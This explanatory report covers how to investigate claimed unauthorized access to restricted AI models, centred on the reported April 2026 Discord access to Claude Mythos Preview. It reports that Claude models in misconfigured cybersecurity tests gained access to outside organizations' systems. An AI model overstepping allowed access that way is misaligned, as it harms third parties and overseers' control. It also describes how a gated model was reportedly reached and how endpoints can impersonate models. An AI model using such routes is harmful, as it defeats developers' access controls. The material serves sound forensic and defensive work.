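# Establishing whether unauthorized access to a restricted AI model actually occurred

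## What has to be shown before anyone can say a restricted model was accessed without permission?

A restricted, or gated, model is an AI model that its developer makes available only to approved people or organizations. Most commercial AI models are open to anyone who registers and pays, but a developer restricts a model when it judges that the model's abilities could cause serious harm if misused. Unauthorized access means reaching the model without permission from whoever is entitled to give it, even by using someone else's valid credentials. When somebody claims or suspects that an outsider has used a restricted model, the developer must establish whether that happened, how extensive the use was and who was responsible.

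Investigators take most of their methods from computer security, but unauthorized access to an AI model is harder to establish than an ordinary break-in. An outsider who queries a model takes no files and leaves no visible sign of intrusion. A request sent with someone else's password looks at first like any other request from the account's owner.

The best-known restricted release is Claude Mythos Preview, from the US company Anthropic. Through Project Glasswing, a program for securing critical software, Anthropic gave the model to launch partners such as Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase and to more than 40 other organizations, so that defenders would have a head start. The worry is that a model good at finding software flaws is also good at attacking them. *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (Axios, 2026) reports that Anthropic's testers found Mythos needed 31 minutes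 to write an exploit (working attack code) for an already disclosed flaw in the core of Windows. OpenAI likewise gives unrestricted versions of its cyber-capable models only to vetted researchers and to government and corporate partners. Biology is also a concern, and Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page offers that model to vetted life scientists as well as vetted cyberdefenders.

A restricted model can share its underlying model with a public one. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, this was the case for the two releases of June 2026. Anyone could use Fable 5, while Mythos 5 had some safeguards lifted and was limited to a small vetted group. Access to Mythos 5 therefore depended on an account's permissions.

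### The path of a request

Users of a restricted model normally send requests over the internet to machines that the developer or a cloud company runs, and do not hold a copy of the model themselves. They usually do this through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. The details vary between providers, but a request typically passes through five steps.

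The server first checks the user's credentials. The user's software sends a password or an API key (a long secret string), and the server looks up the account it belongs to. This identifies the account but not the person using it. The server then checks whether the account may use the model named in the request. If the model is restricted and the account lacks permission, the server should return only an error message. Otherwise, the system routes the request to machines that run the model, or sometimes to a different model. With Fable 5, Anthropic diverts requests in riskier areas to a fallback path, which is used in under 5% of sessions on average, according to WinBuzzer's *Anthropic Unveils Claude Fable 5 as a Mythos Class AI Model* (2026). An investigator therefore needs to know which model produced the output as well as which one the user requested. The model generates its output, and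 the server returns it. The system writes logs during this process, but providers differ in what they record and how long they keep it.

A request can reach a restricted model through the developer's own API or by several other paths. WaveSpeed's *Claude Mythos Preview Access 2026*, a vendor's blog post, lists three cloud platforms through which approved participants can use Mythos Preview: Amazon Bedrock, Google Vertex AI and Microsoft Foundry. Developers' employees have internal accounts, and contractors may work in an environment that a vendor manages. *Anthropic Probes Alleged Unauthorized Access to AI Security Tool Mythos* (Underhill, 2026) describes a vendor environment as the reported route in the Mythos Preview case of April 2026. Resellers may also pass their customers' requests through their own accounts. Each additional path can leave part of the evidence with another company.

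### Exposure, attempt, access, use and theft

News reports often describe very different situations as "access". An investigator has to keep them apart, because each needs its own proof.

| Situation | What it means | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | An outsider could have reached the model | A working key or open route, and the dates on which it worked |
| Attempted access | An outsider sent a request and the system refused it | A record of the refusal, and grounds for thinking the sender was an outsider |
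| Successful access | The restricted model answered an outsider at least once | A record of a completed answer from that model, and proof that the sender lacked permission |
| Sustained use | An outsider kept coming back | Many such records over time, linked to the same person or group |
| Theft of weights | Someone copied the files that make up the trained model | Traces of file copying or large outbound transfers, or the model running on machines outside the developer's control |

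The last row differs in kind from the others because whoever has a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, has the model. A developer can cancel a stolen key, but it cannot stop a thief from running stolen weights on private machines, and its request logs will not record that use. Successful queries, however many, are not evidence that anyone took the weights. Heavy use can still let someone copy some of a model's abilities through distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another.

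Two episodes at xAI, the company that makes the Grok models, show how access can be exposed without public proof that anyone used it. On 1 May 2025 the security news site KrebsOnSecurity (2025) reported that an xAI employee had published an API key on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. GitGuardian, a company that scans for leaked secrets, found that the key could reach at least 60 fine-tuned and private models, including unreleased versions of Grok and a model named "grok-spacex-2024-11-04". GitGuardian had alerted the employee on 2 March. The key still worked on 30 April, when GitGuardian alerted xAI's security team, and the page holding it disappeared a few hours later.

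On 13 July 2025, Marko Elez, who worked for the US government's Department of Government Efficiency, posted a script containing another xAI key, as KrebsOnSecurity (2025) reported the next day. Philippe Caturegli of the security consultancy Seralys said the key gave access to at least 52 models, the newest created on 9 July. Elez's page came down soon after Caturegli emailed him, but the key still worked when the article appeared, so anyone who had copied it could have kept using it.

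Neither article reports that a malicious outsider queried a model. This is weak evidence either way, since checking would have required xAI's own records and xAI did not comment on the first leak. Even those records could be misread. To learn that a key works and which models it opens, someone most likely has to send it to the server, so xAI's logs for those weeks may include requests from well-meaning researchers. Anyone who counted every unfamiliar user as an intruder would overstate what happened.

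### What makes access unauthorized

A developer limits access through contract terms, such as a rule that only named employees may use the model or that customers may not resell it, and through technical controls, such as the permission check. The developer can reasonably call access unauthorized when someone violates the terms or bypasses the controls. Whether the same conduct is a crime is a narrower question. In the United States, it falls mainly under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), which prohibits accessing a computer "without authorization" or in a way that "exceeds authorized access".

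The Supreme Court interpreted those words in *Van Buren v. United States* (No. 19-783) in June 2021. Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had looked up information in a government database for private reasons, though his employer allowed him to use it only for work. The Court sided with him by a vote of six to three. Under the majority's "gates-up-or-down inquiry," a person either can or cannot enter a computer system, and either can or cannot enter a particular area within it. Van Buren's credentials gave him access to the database, so his improper motive did not make the search hacking.

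Kerr (2021), in *The Supreme Court Reins In the CFAA in Van Buren*, reads the decision as making the CFAA a trespass law, under which breaking a website's terms of service is not a crime. He notes that the Court hints in one footnote that the test is authentication, meaning whether a user's credentials let him in, but expressly leaves open in another whether only code can bar access or whether a contract or policy can too. That question matters a good deal for restricted models, because developers rely on both technical barriers and written terms.

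Under the Department of Justice's charging policy for the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, updated in May 2022, federal prosecutors will not charge someone with exceeding authorized access unless code or configuration, and not merely a contract, divides the computer into areas. The defendant must also have known the facts that made the access unauthorized. The barrier need not have worked, and even a failed one can help prove that the defendant knew he should not be there. Prosecutors should decline cases of good-faith security research, which would probably cover a researcher who tests a leaked key only to report it.

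If a contractor cleared for one model uses a colleague's key to open a second model that the contractor's own account was blocked from using, the case for a CFAA violation is strong. If nobody had configured the block and the contractor only had to type a different model name, the developer can still say that it never gave permission. Under *Van Buren*, though, this looks more like a breach of the developer's terms than unauthorized access, unless courts decide that a written prohibition can count as a barrier. The Justice Department leaves a little room for treating a written prohibition that way, in a narrow exception for agreements that bar a person from an area in all circumstances. An investigator would want the account's settings from the day of the access and whatever the contractor had received in writing about the second model.

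An approved user who lends a login raises a different problem, because every technical check succeeds. In August 2025, the federal Third Circuit appeals court decided *NRA Group v. Durenleau*, in which one employee had used another's password. Sidley's *Van Buren in Action* (2025) reports that, under the ruling, current employees with legitimate access do not violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act by breaking workplace computer policies, absent "code-based hacking". The judges wrote that "the gates were up" even if the employer's policies were road signs telling the women to stop (Mondaq, *Gates Down*). In its *Application to Recall and Stay Mandate to Justice Alito* (2025), the employer argued that the Third Circuit had narrowed the statute against its plain text.

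Both women in *Durenleau* already had access to their employer's system, so the case offers limited protection to an outsider who borrows a login to a restricted model. In *AI Agents and the CFAA*, Kerr (2026) proposes a test that fits the outsider better, under which a borrower has the account holder's authorization only while acting as the account holder's agent. An assistant who runs queries for an approved researcher would pass this test, but a friend who wants to try the model for himself would not. According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), the Ninth Circuit, another federal appeals court, held in *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016) that a platform may revoke a third party's access even where users shared their credentials willingly. A clear written warning from the developer can therefore make a borrower's access unauthorized from that day on,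 even if its status was ambiguous before.

A buyer may pay a reseller for access without knowing that the reseller has no right to sell it. The developer can truthfully record this as unauthorized access, because nobody entitled to grant permission has done so. Prosecutors who follow the charging policy should be unlikely to charge the buyer, who did not know the relevant facts. The reseller is in a worse position, though the law on who "accesses" a computer is changing. On 4 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit ruled for the AI company Perplexity, whose software agent shopped on Amazon for its users. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the judges treated the user as accessing Amazon, because Perplexity's servers communicated with Amazon's only through the user's computer. A reseller that sends requests from its own servers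 lacks that defense, and its case looks closer to Power Ventures. However, the court was reviewing a preliminary injunction and, as ZwillGen notes, did not reach the question of authorization.

### Confirmation, scope and attribution

Investigators can leave legal labels until they have the facts. The standard American guidance for gathering facts comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), the third revision of NIST's incident-response guide, SP 800-61, defines an event as any observable occurrence that involves computing assets, such as a login attempt. It defines an incident more narrowly, as an occurrence that actually or imminently jeopardizes, without lawful authority, the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or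 a system, or that violates or imminently threatens to violate the law, security policies or acceptable use policies.

By that definition, a single refused request to a restricted model is an event but usually not an incident. A working key posted on a public page is an incident even if nobody ever uses it, because the threat is imminent. Lending a login in breach of the developer's use policy is also an incident, whether or not it violates the CFAA. A company can therefore announce an "incident" without admitting that an outsider used its model.

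Nelson and colleagues advise organizations to declare an incident when the facts meet criteria set beforehand, taking known false positives into account. They also recommend giving outsiders a way to report problems and having staff who take those reports seriously. GitGuardian sent its first warning about the xAI key to the employee who had leaked it, and the security team did not hear about the leak until two months later.

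To establish that someone accessed a restricted model without permission, investigators must show that the model returned a completed answer and that whoever received it lacked permission. One well-documented request is enough. Establishing that no unauthorized access occurred takes much more evidence, because investigators need usable records for every access path over the whole period in question. If records are missing, they can say only that they found no evidence of unauthorized access, which is a weaker claim than saying none occurred.

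Scope covers how many people, accounts, requests, days and models the access involved, and what the outsiders did with it. Nelson and colleagues say sizing an incident is one of the hardest parts of investigating it, and warn that a superficial search leads to underestimates while the intruder continues elsewhere. An investigator who finds one misused key should check the same users' other keys, the other platforms that host the model and any other restricted models within reach. Counts can also mislead, because a reseller's single account may represent hundreds of buyers.

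Attribution means determining which account, person, organization or state was responsible. The account may be clear from the first log entry, while the person using it remains unknown for months or permanently. Under the NIST guidance, investigators should determine the sequence of events but only "attempt to determine" which threat actors took part. A developer can therefore confirm that access occurred without being able to name anyone. Knowing who claims to have had access also does not confirm that the claim is true.

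All three findings depend on evidence that expires. WinBuzzer reports a 30-day retention period for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 traffic. The Department of Justice lets its lawyers act to preserve electronic evidence before they complete the usual consultations, because such evidence often disappears quickly. Nelson and colleagues do not expect a formal chain of custody in every incident, meaning a record of who held each item and that nobody altered it. But a developer that may end up in court, or in a public dispute with the person who claims access, has to decide whether to keep one before it knows whether the claim is true.

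## What is known about the reported access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026?

On 21 April 2026, Bloomberg reported in *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) that a small group of outsiders was using Mythos Preview. Anthropic said it was investigating. As of early December 2026 it appears to have published no finding, so almost everything known about the case still comes from that one article and its anonymous source.

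### The limited release and the report

Mythos became publicly known before its release, when Fortune reported its existence after a security lapse exposed details in a public database (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*). Anthropic announced the model and Project Glasswing on 7 April, Bloomberg reported the next day in *Anthropic Limits Mythos Model Release in Bid to Stave Off Hacks* (2026). Anthropic described Mythos Preview as a "limited-release research preview" for certain customers, and said its own staff used the model heavily.

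Two weeks later, there was still no full public list of who had access, as Tech Brew's *A random Discord group got Anthropic’s Mythos before CISA did* noted. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the main US agency for civilian cyber defense, did not have access, but that the National Security Agency (NSA) was already using the model. A user missing from the published list of partners was therefore not necessarily unauthorized.

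Bloomberg's source said a handful of people in a private online forum got into Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it. According to the extract in Slashdot's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users*, they were in a channel on the chat service Discord whose members hunt for information about unreleased AI models. One participant had done contract work evaluating Anthropic's models and had permission to use some of them. The group made an educated guess about Mythos Preview's online location, using details of Anthropic's naming format from a data breach at Mercor, a startup that works with several AI developers. Bloomberg withheld the name of the company that gave the contractor access, citing security. Kyars (2026) traced the public evidence in the blog post *Mythos* and found no credible source that discloses the model's online location.

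If this story is right, most of the group presumably had no permission to use any restricted Anthropic model. It is less clear whether the contractor did, because that depends on what the contractor's account was supposed to give access to. Kyars infers that the vendor's environment tied permissions too loosely to the account, so anyone who used the account and knew the model's location could run the model. His explanation fits the story, but he had not seen the vendor's settings.

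### How good Bloomberg's evidence was

Bloomberg viewed documentation, and a source who requested anonymity for fear of reprisal supported the account with screenshots and a live demonstration of the model, according to the passage reproduced in Daring Fireball's *Unauthorized Users in Discord Group Had Weekslong Access* (2026).

The source also seems to have been the contractor. In the extract on Slashdot, "the person" who describes how the group got in is the person whose access it used. Such a witness knows the events first-hand and was admitting to something that could end a career, which is a reason to believe the core of the story. But the witness also had good reason to play down what the group did with the model. The source told Bloomberg that the group had run no cybersecurity prompts and preferred tasks such as building simple websites, partly so that Anthropic would not notice.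 Screenshots cannot establish that, since they show only what somebody chose to keep.

The people claiming access also had an incentive to exaggerate. In SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026), Tim Mackey of the security firm Black Duck compared Anthropic's marketing to a capture-the-flag contest (a hacking game with a hidden prize) in which even a claim of access counts as success. That incentive would be stronger than usual for members of a forum devoted to unreleased models.

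The live demonstration is the strongest evidence, but on its own it can show access only on the day it took place, not that access began on 7 April or that the group used the model regularly. The demonstrator could also have passed off a public model's answers as those of Mythos Preview. A challenge prompt, a unique text that Anthropic could look up in its logs, would have largely resolved this doubt, but no public information indicates that anyone used one.

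Still, fooling a news organization with a staged demonstration and matching documents would have taken some effort, and Anthropic does not appear to have publicly disputed the report. More likely than not, somebody in the group reached the model. How long the access lasted and what the group did with it are much less certain.

### What other outlets added

Many outlets carried the story within a week, but their coverage does not seem to include independent evidence that the access happened. Agence France-Presse got Anthropic's statement directly from the company, as Daily Sabah's *Anthropic probes unauthorized access to its advanced Mythos AI model* shows, but took its account of the access from Bloomberg. Quiroz-Gutierrez asked Anthropic for comment and received no immediate reply. Arab News' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026) credited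 Bloomberg in its headline. An investigator should count these articles as a single source.

Some retellings made the evidence sound broader than it was. Bloomberg cited one person, but Tech Brew wrote that the Discord group told Bloomberg about the access, and The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* said the group provided the proof. A 29 April update to devtake's *A Discord group guessed Anthropic's URL pattern and walked into Claude Mythos* (2026) said that Anthropic had "publicly confirmed" the access and that other outlets corroborated the method, but two of the headlines it listed in support said only that Anthropic was investigating.

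Outlets also disagreed about details that an investigator would need.

- **Date of first access.** Bloomberg's source put it on the day of the announcement, which was 7 April. Breached.company's *Mythos Inside* dates both the launch and the access to 10 April, which looks like a plain error. Doyle (2026), in *Rogue users allegedly access Anthropic’s restricted Claude Mythos model*, has the group making many attempts after the debut before it finally got in, and this is hard to reconcile with access on the first day. A log search should start before 7 April in any case, because the contractor's account may well be older than the release.
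- **The contractor's role.** Bloomberg described a participant with permission to use Anthropic models. PointGuard AI's *A Contractor’s Keys Unlocked Anthropic’s Restricted Mythos AI Preview* refers to a "credential compromise", which would suggest that the contractor was a victim of theft.
- **The guess.** The Next Web has the group guessing a web address. Shane Fry of RunSafe Security told Underhill that the users had reportedly just changed a model name. The two actions could leave different traces in the logs, and Fry did not claim to know first-hand.
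- **Mercor's part.** The full headline of Breached.company's article has the group entering through "Mercor’s Backdoor". In Bloomberg's account, the Mercor breach supplied only information. Kyars cites a report that Mercor had confirmed a security incident, so the breach itself has separate support, but its link to Mythos rests on Bloomberg's source.

It is also unclear which vendor was involved, according to the Financial Review, as quoted by Jungco in *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI*. No one has publicly established that the company that gave the contractor access is the one whose environment Anthropic was investigating.

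A few commentators argued that others must have got in too. David Lindner of Contrast Security told Fortune that thousands of people at the approved companies probably had access, and that if a random Discord forum could reach the model, China already had. The number of people with access is a sensible reason to worry about exposure, but the claim about China is speculation, and Lindner offered no evidence for it.

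### What Anthropic said

Anthropic's spokesperson said the company was investigating "a report claiming unauthorized access" to Mythos Preview through one of its third-party vendor environments. This confirms that Anthropic was looking into the report, but not that anyone got in. The word "claiming" also covers the vendor's environment, so Anthropic did not concede that the environment had a weakness. AFP opened its story by saying that Anthropic was investigating unauthorized access, which presented the claim as fact.

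Anthropic also said it had found no evidence of effects beyond the vendor's environment. Most outlets paraphrased this statement, and their wording differs. Slashdot's summary reports "no evidence" that "the access" extended beyond the vendor's environment or affected Anthropic's own systems. SiliconANGLE reports no "indication" that "the activity" did so, while The Next Web mentions only "core systems". Because the phrase "the access" may be a journalist's, it cannot be treated as an admission by Anthropic that access occurred.

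The reassurance about Anthropic's systems became stronger as news outlets repeated it. HackRead's *Discord-Linked Group Accessed Anthropic’s Claude Mythos AI in Vendor Breach* reported no evidence of impact on core systems. SC Media's *Anthropic probes alleged third-party breach of Claude Mythos*, which relied on HackRead, stated that the breach had affected no Anthropic systems and had stayed within the vendor's environment, and attributed this to a spokesperson. Anthropic had reported only that it had found no evidence of such effects, within about a day of Bloomberg's article. It has not said which records it had checked by then.

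It is also unclear what "its own systems" covers. If the vendor's environment only forwarded requests, the group's answers came from machines the vendor did not control. Anthropic most likely meant that nobody had broken into its internal network. Even if so, outsiders could still have sent the model thousands of prompts.

The quoted statement does not include the dates of any access, the number of people and accounts, the content of the prompts or whether anyone had closed the route. The vendor's records could help establish most of these details. Anthropic also did not respond publicly to the claim with the widest implications, that the group could reach "a slew of other unreleased Anthropic AI models". If that claim was true, an investigation confined to Mythos Preview would have been too narrow.

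### What followed

Quiroz-Gutierrez wrote on 23 April, citing Bloomberg, that the group still had access. Whether or when that access ended is not public. Jungco reports the closest thing to an official response, a statement by the Reserve Bank of Australia that it was working with regulators and government agencies to assess the implications for the financial system, which is very different from investigating what happened.

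Neither Anthropic nor the vendor nor any public authority appears to have published a finding. Anthropic may well have reached a conclusion and withheld it for legal or contractual reasons, so its silence is poor evidence of whether the access occurred.

Anthropic kept expanding the program, and on 2 June it was preparing to announce 150 more organizations, which would bring the total to about 200, according to Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). This might suggest that Anthropic considered the problem solved or minor, but it could equally have had other reasons for going ahead. Ten days later, Anthropic disabled Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for all customers after a government directive to keep foreign nationals from using the models. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test* (2026) traces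 the shutdown to a dispute, separate from the April case, over a reported jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards).

The term "unauthorized access" also describes a separate set of incidents, in which Claude models gained access to other organizations' systems. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that this had happened to three outside organizations, and a letter from Rep. Casar's office dates the earliest incident to April 2026. The models acted during cybersecurity tests that a misconfiguration had left connected to the internet.

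Anthropic disclosed far more about those incidents. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company first scanned about 141,000 transcripts, then discovered that it had missed a set containing a fourth incident. It then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. The missed incident is a good reason not to rely heavily on the company's April assurance, which came much sooner after the first report and did not describe the search behind it.

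### The story that Mythos breached the NSA

A different claim about Mythos appeared in June. Headlines called both stories a "breach", but the April question was whether outsiders had gained access to the model. The June story was about what Mythos, which the government was entitled to use, did to the government's own computers.

On 11 June, Senator Mark Warner told a Senate hearing that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. He attributed the claim to General Joshua Rudd, who leads the NSA and US Cyber Command. The Economist printed the remark on 14 June, according to The CyberSec Guru's *The Mythos/NSA Breach Claim*. A week later, Mishra (2026) omitted "almost" from the headline, *Mythos broke into all US NSA classified systems in hours*, and called the event a "breach" in the text. Some social media users rephrased the quotation as "NSA confirms a breach",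 according to Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened*, but the NSA had not confirmed a breach.

Shashank Joshi, who wrote the Economist article, replied on X that it would be a mistake to read the line literally and that he should have added caveats. International Business Times' *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims* dates his post to 21 June and describes the event as an authorized red-team drill, in which an organization attacks its own systems to test them. The same outlet had also published the literal version in *Anthropic's Mythos AI Cracked 'Almost All' US Classified Systems in Hours*, though it noted that no government agency had publicly confirmed the claim.

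An unnamed US official then gave the Associated Press a milder account, which appears in KIRO 7's *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*. The official said that Mythos had identified vulnerabilities within hours, but that this did not mean it could exploit them in that time. It is therefore still uncertain how far the model got in the test. Neither Warner nor the official described an intrusion by outsiders, and the test has no bearing on whether the Discord group used Mythos Preview.

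### Claims and their status

| Claim | Source | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders used Mythos Preview | One anonymous participant, with documents, screenshots and a live demonstration, via Bloomberg | Probable; Anthropic has not publicly confirmed it |
| Access began on 7 April and regular use followed | The same participant | Unconfirmed; Breached.company gives 10 April, probably in error |
| The route combined a contractor's access, a guessed location and information from the Mercor breach | The same participant | Unconfirmed; only the Mercor breach has separate support |
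| The group ran no cybersecurity prompts | The same participant | Unverified, and in the group's interest to say |
| The group could reach other unreleased Anthropic models | The same participant | Unverified; no public answer from Anthropic |
| No evidence of effects beyond the vendor's environment | Anthropic, via Slashdot and SiliconANGLE | An early company statement; the search behind it is not public |
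| Anthropic confirmed the access | devtake | Unsupported; Anthropic said it was investigating a report |
| China also has access | David Lindner, via Quiroz-Gutierrez | Speculation |
| Mythos breached the NSA from outside | Social media posts that distorted Warner's remark | Unsupported; the remark concerned an authorized government test |

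## How can an outsider's claim of access be tested?

People who claim to have accessed a restricted model usually offer evidence. Its value depends on how easily someone without access could have produced it. The table lists types of evidence from easiest to hardest to fake.

| What the claimant offers | How someone without access could produce it | What it gives an investigator if genuine |
|---|---|---|
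| A boast | Write a post | A name and a date to look into |
| A screenshot | Edit a web page or generate an image | Perhaps a model name, an account or a time |
| Sample outputs | Use another model, or copy an approved user's text | Text to compare with logs or check for a watermark |
| A live demonstration | Put another model behind a convincing interface | Evidence of access on that day |
| A request identifier | Copy one from a real user | One specific log entry |
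| A challenge prompt that turns up in the logs | Persuade someone with access to submit it | An account, a model and a time |

Anyone can fake a screenshot by changing the words on a web page first, and image generators have made faking one even easier. According to a forum post, *Discord hackers accessed Anthropic Mythos AI by vendor and URL guessing*, someone impersonating the hacking group ShinyHunters used AI-generated screenshots to claim credit for the Mythos Preview access, but researchers dismissed the screenshots. No other source appears to confirm this story, so it is weak evidence.

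A live demonstration like the one given to Bloomberg is better, especially if the viewer chooses the task so that the claimant cannot prepare the answer in advance.

A request identifier is a unique string that many services attach to each answer. An outsider cannot easily invent a valid one, and the company that issued it can look it up. *One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026), a study of how to recognize models from their answers, published such identifiers with its raw data so that any company it named could check the results. An identifier shows that a request took place, but not that the claimant sent it.

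### A genuine sample behind a doubtful claim

Even a genuine sample can support the wrong conclusion. On 6 February 2025, a user called "emirking" claimed on the cybercrime forum BreachForums to have more than 20 million access codes for OpenAI accounts. Malwarebytes' *20 million OpenAI accounts offered for sale* (2025), published the next day, said the post suggested that the seller had found codes for bypassing OpenAI's authentication.

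Three days later, the security firm KELA concluded instead that OpenAI had not been breached. The seller had shared a sample of 30 logins, and KELA's *No, OpenAI Wasn't Breached* (2025) reports that all 30 were already in the firm's collection of data from infostealers, a type of malware that copies saved passwords and other information from infected computers. The logins came from 14 sources that sell or share stolen data, and the infections dated from October 2023 to July 2024. They involved several malware families, which is hard to reconcile with a single break-in at OpenAI. KELA also found that 23 of the 28 email addresses in the sample had been used to register for other services, a sign that they belonged to real people.

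OpenAI told SecurityWeek that it had seen no evidence "to date" connecting the claim to a compromise of its systems. KELA's analysis supports this, but the seller chose the 30 logins, so they may not represent the full set and cannot show whether the other 20 million existed. If they had been a random sample, it would be reasonable to infer that at least about 90% of the full set came from infostealers. KELA also sells monitoring for stolen credentials, so it has an interest in emphasizing that threat, but its explanation fits the evidence much better than a breach of OpenAI does.

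Any account whose stolen password still worked was exposed. If one of those accounts had permission to use a restricted model, the developer would need to check whether anyone had used the stolen password to access the model.

### The challenge test

Because a challenge prompt is random and new, the claimant cannot pass the test with old screenshots or copied records. A developer could run the test as follows:

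1. The investigator draws eight words at random from a list of 2,000, which allows more than 10²⁶ sequences, and checks that the chosen sequence is not already in the logs.
2. The investigator submits a different random text through a legitimate account on each access path and confirms that a log search finds it. Without this step, an empty result might only mean that the search does not work.
3. The investigator privately sends the claimant the eight words, a harmless task such as writing a short story that includes them, and a deadline of perhaps an hour.
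4. The claimant submits the prompt and returns the full answer, the time and any request identifier.
5. The investigator searches the logs of every access path, including refused requests and requests to other models, and compares any logged answer with the one the claimant returned.

If the words appear in the logs, the entry should identify the account and the model. The test proves access only on the day of the test, but the investigator can then examine the account's earlier requests, which may show when the access began. An approved user could have submitted the prompt as a favor to the claimant, but the developer would still know which account to ask about.

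The developer is asking the claimant to use the model again, so it should give written permission for that one request. Otherwise the claimant may reasonably suspect a trap.

A journalist can act as a go-between when the claimant wants to remain anonymous. The developer gives the journalist the random text, the journalist passes it to the source, and the source sends the answer back the same way. Alternatively, the journalist can choose the text, watch the source submit it and ask the developer to search for it, so that the developer cannot close the route before the test. Either way, the journalist should ask which access paths and dates the search covered.

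A journalist acting as go-between can withhold the source's name, but the developer's logs will still show which account was used. Passing the test could therefore incriminate a contractor who uses a personal login, and the journalist should explain this beforehand. If a source declines for this reason, the refusal is only weak evidence that the claim is false.

A failed test is also ambiguous. The claim may be false, but the developer may have closed the route since the claimant last used it, or the claimant may have been afraid to send the request. A reseller may have altered the prompt before forwarding it. The request may also have gone through a partner's platform whose records the developer did not search. Finding the words in a different model's logs would be more informative, because it would suggest the claimant was mistaken about which model they had reached.

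The claimant might also return a good answer that doesn't appear in the developer's logs. It most likely came from another company's model, but it could have come from stolen weights running on private machines. The developer should therefore check whether the answer resembles those of the restricted model before dismissing the claim.

### Putting numbers on the evidence

Odds make it easier to combine evidence of different strengths. A 10% chance that a claim is true means odds of 1 to 9. Under Bayes' rule, an investigator multiplies the odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false.

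Suppose a developer initially thinks there is a 10% chance that the claim is true, which is odds of 1 to 9. It then receives a screenshot that is twice as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, so the odds become 2 to 9, or about 18%. The claimant then passes a challenge test, which is a thousand times as likely if the claim is true, so the odds become 2,000 to 9, or over 99%. A developer that started at 1% would end up at about 95%.

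These numbers are only illustrative. The chance of guessing eight random words is far smaller than one in a thousand, but the ratio must also allow for more likely problems, such as a leak of the text or an approved user helping the claimant. Investigators should also be careful when multiplying ratios for related evidence. Five screenshots from one person are only slightly stronger evidence than one, because someone willing to fake the first could fake the rest.

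The same method works for a failed test. If a genuine claimant would pass 70% of the time and a false one almost never, failure multiplies the odds that the claim is genuine by about 0.3. The 18% then falls to about 6%, which is probably still too high to close the case if the model is dangerous.

### Whether the model was really the restricted one

Someone who cannot see the logs has to judge from the answers which model produced them. Asking the model its name is unreliable, because whoever runs the service can add hidden instructions that make a cheap model give its name as Mythos.

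Models can also misidentify themselves without being told to. *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (2024) describes models that claim to be a different model when asked directly, or that name the wrong company as their creator. Krishna and Jain (2026), in *STEMMA*, questioned 16 models indirectly, for example by hiding the question in a story or a picture. Depending on the model, between 0% and 82% of conversations included a plainly stated wrong identity. Krishna and Jain designed these questions to confuse the models and expected the models to do adequately when asked directly, so ordinary users would probably see fewer errors. Newer versions also did better, with the rate for the Chinese model Kimi falling from 61% to 11% between versions K2.5 and K2.6. Even a correct name would be weak evidence of access, because it is easy to fake.

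Model fingerprinting relies on patterns that are harder to imitate. An investigator asks a known model a set of questions and keeps the answers as a reference. They then ask the unknown endpoint (the address where users send requests) the same questions and measure how much the answers differ.

Bruckner did this with one-word answers. The test used ten tasks, such as naming a random number, a color or a city, in four languages each, for a total of 40 questions. Models are bad at answering randomly, and each has its own bias. When asked for a number from 1 to 100, Claude Sonnet 5 favored 47, while Qwen3-Max answered 42 every time. Bruckner put each question to 165 models 30 times, or 15 times for expensive models, and compared how often each answer appeared. The distance between two models' fingerprints is the Jensen–Shannon divergence averaged over all the questions. For each question, the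 divergence is 0 if both models give each answer at the same rate and 1 if they have no answers in common.

The distance between two halves of the same model's answers was typically 0.14, compared with typically 0.46 between different models' answers. An investigator accepts the claimed identity if the distance is below a chosen threshold. With the threshold set to make the two error rates equal, the test wrongly rejected 7.3% of genuine matches and accepted the same percentage of impostors. With only eight of the 40 questions, or about 120 queries, the error rate was 10.6%.

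At a 7.3% error rate, a match is about 13 times as likely if the endpoint serves the claimed model as if it serves another. In the earlier example, this would raise the probability from 18% to about 74%, so a fingerprint is much stronger evidence than a screenshot and much weaker than a logged challenge prompt. The real figure could be lower, because Bruckner's impostors were the other models in the study, and a careful faker would choose a model closely related to the claimed one.

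A model's answers can also vary with the provider that serves it. When different providers served the same model, the typical distance between their answers rose to 0.23, and 10 of 34 such pairs differed more than some pairs of unrelated models. If a claimant used a vendor's environment, the developer should collect its reference answers through that same environment. Bruckner also had to exclude models whose hidden reasoning users cannot turn off, so the method may not work on every restricted model.

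An investigator also often does not know how much randomness a service adds to its answers. In tests for *DISTDNA*, Hu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found that a modest change in this setting could alter a model's answers as much as switching to a related model. They therefore collected several reference fingerprints for each model under different settings. To identify an unknown model, they asked it 20 questions four times each, converted the answers into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and looked for the closest reference.

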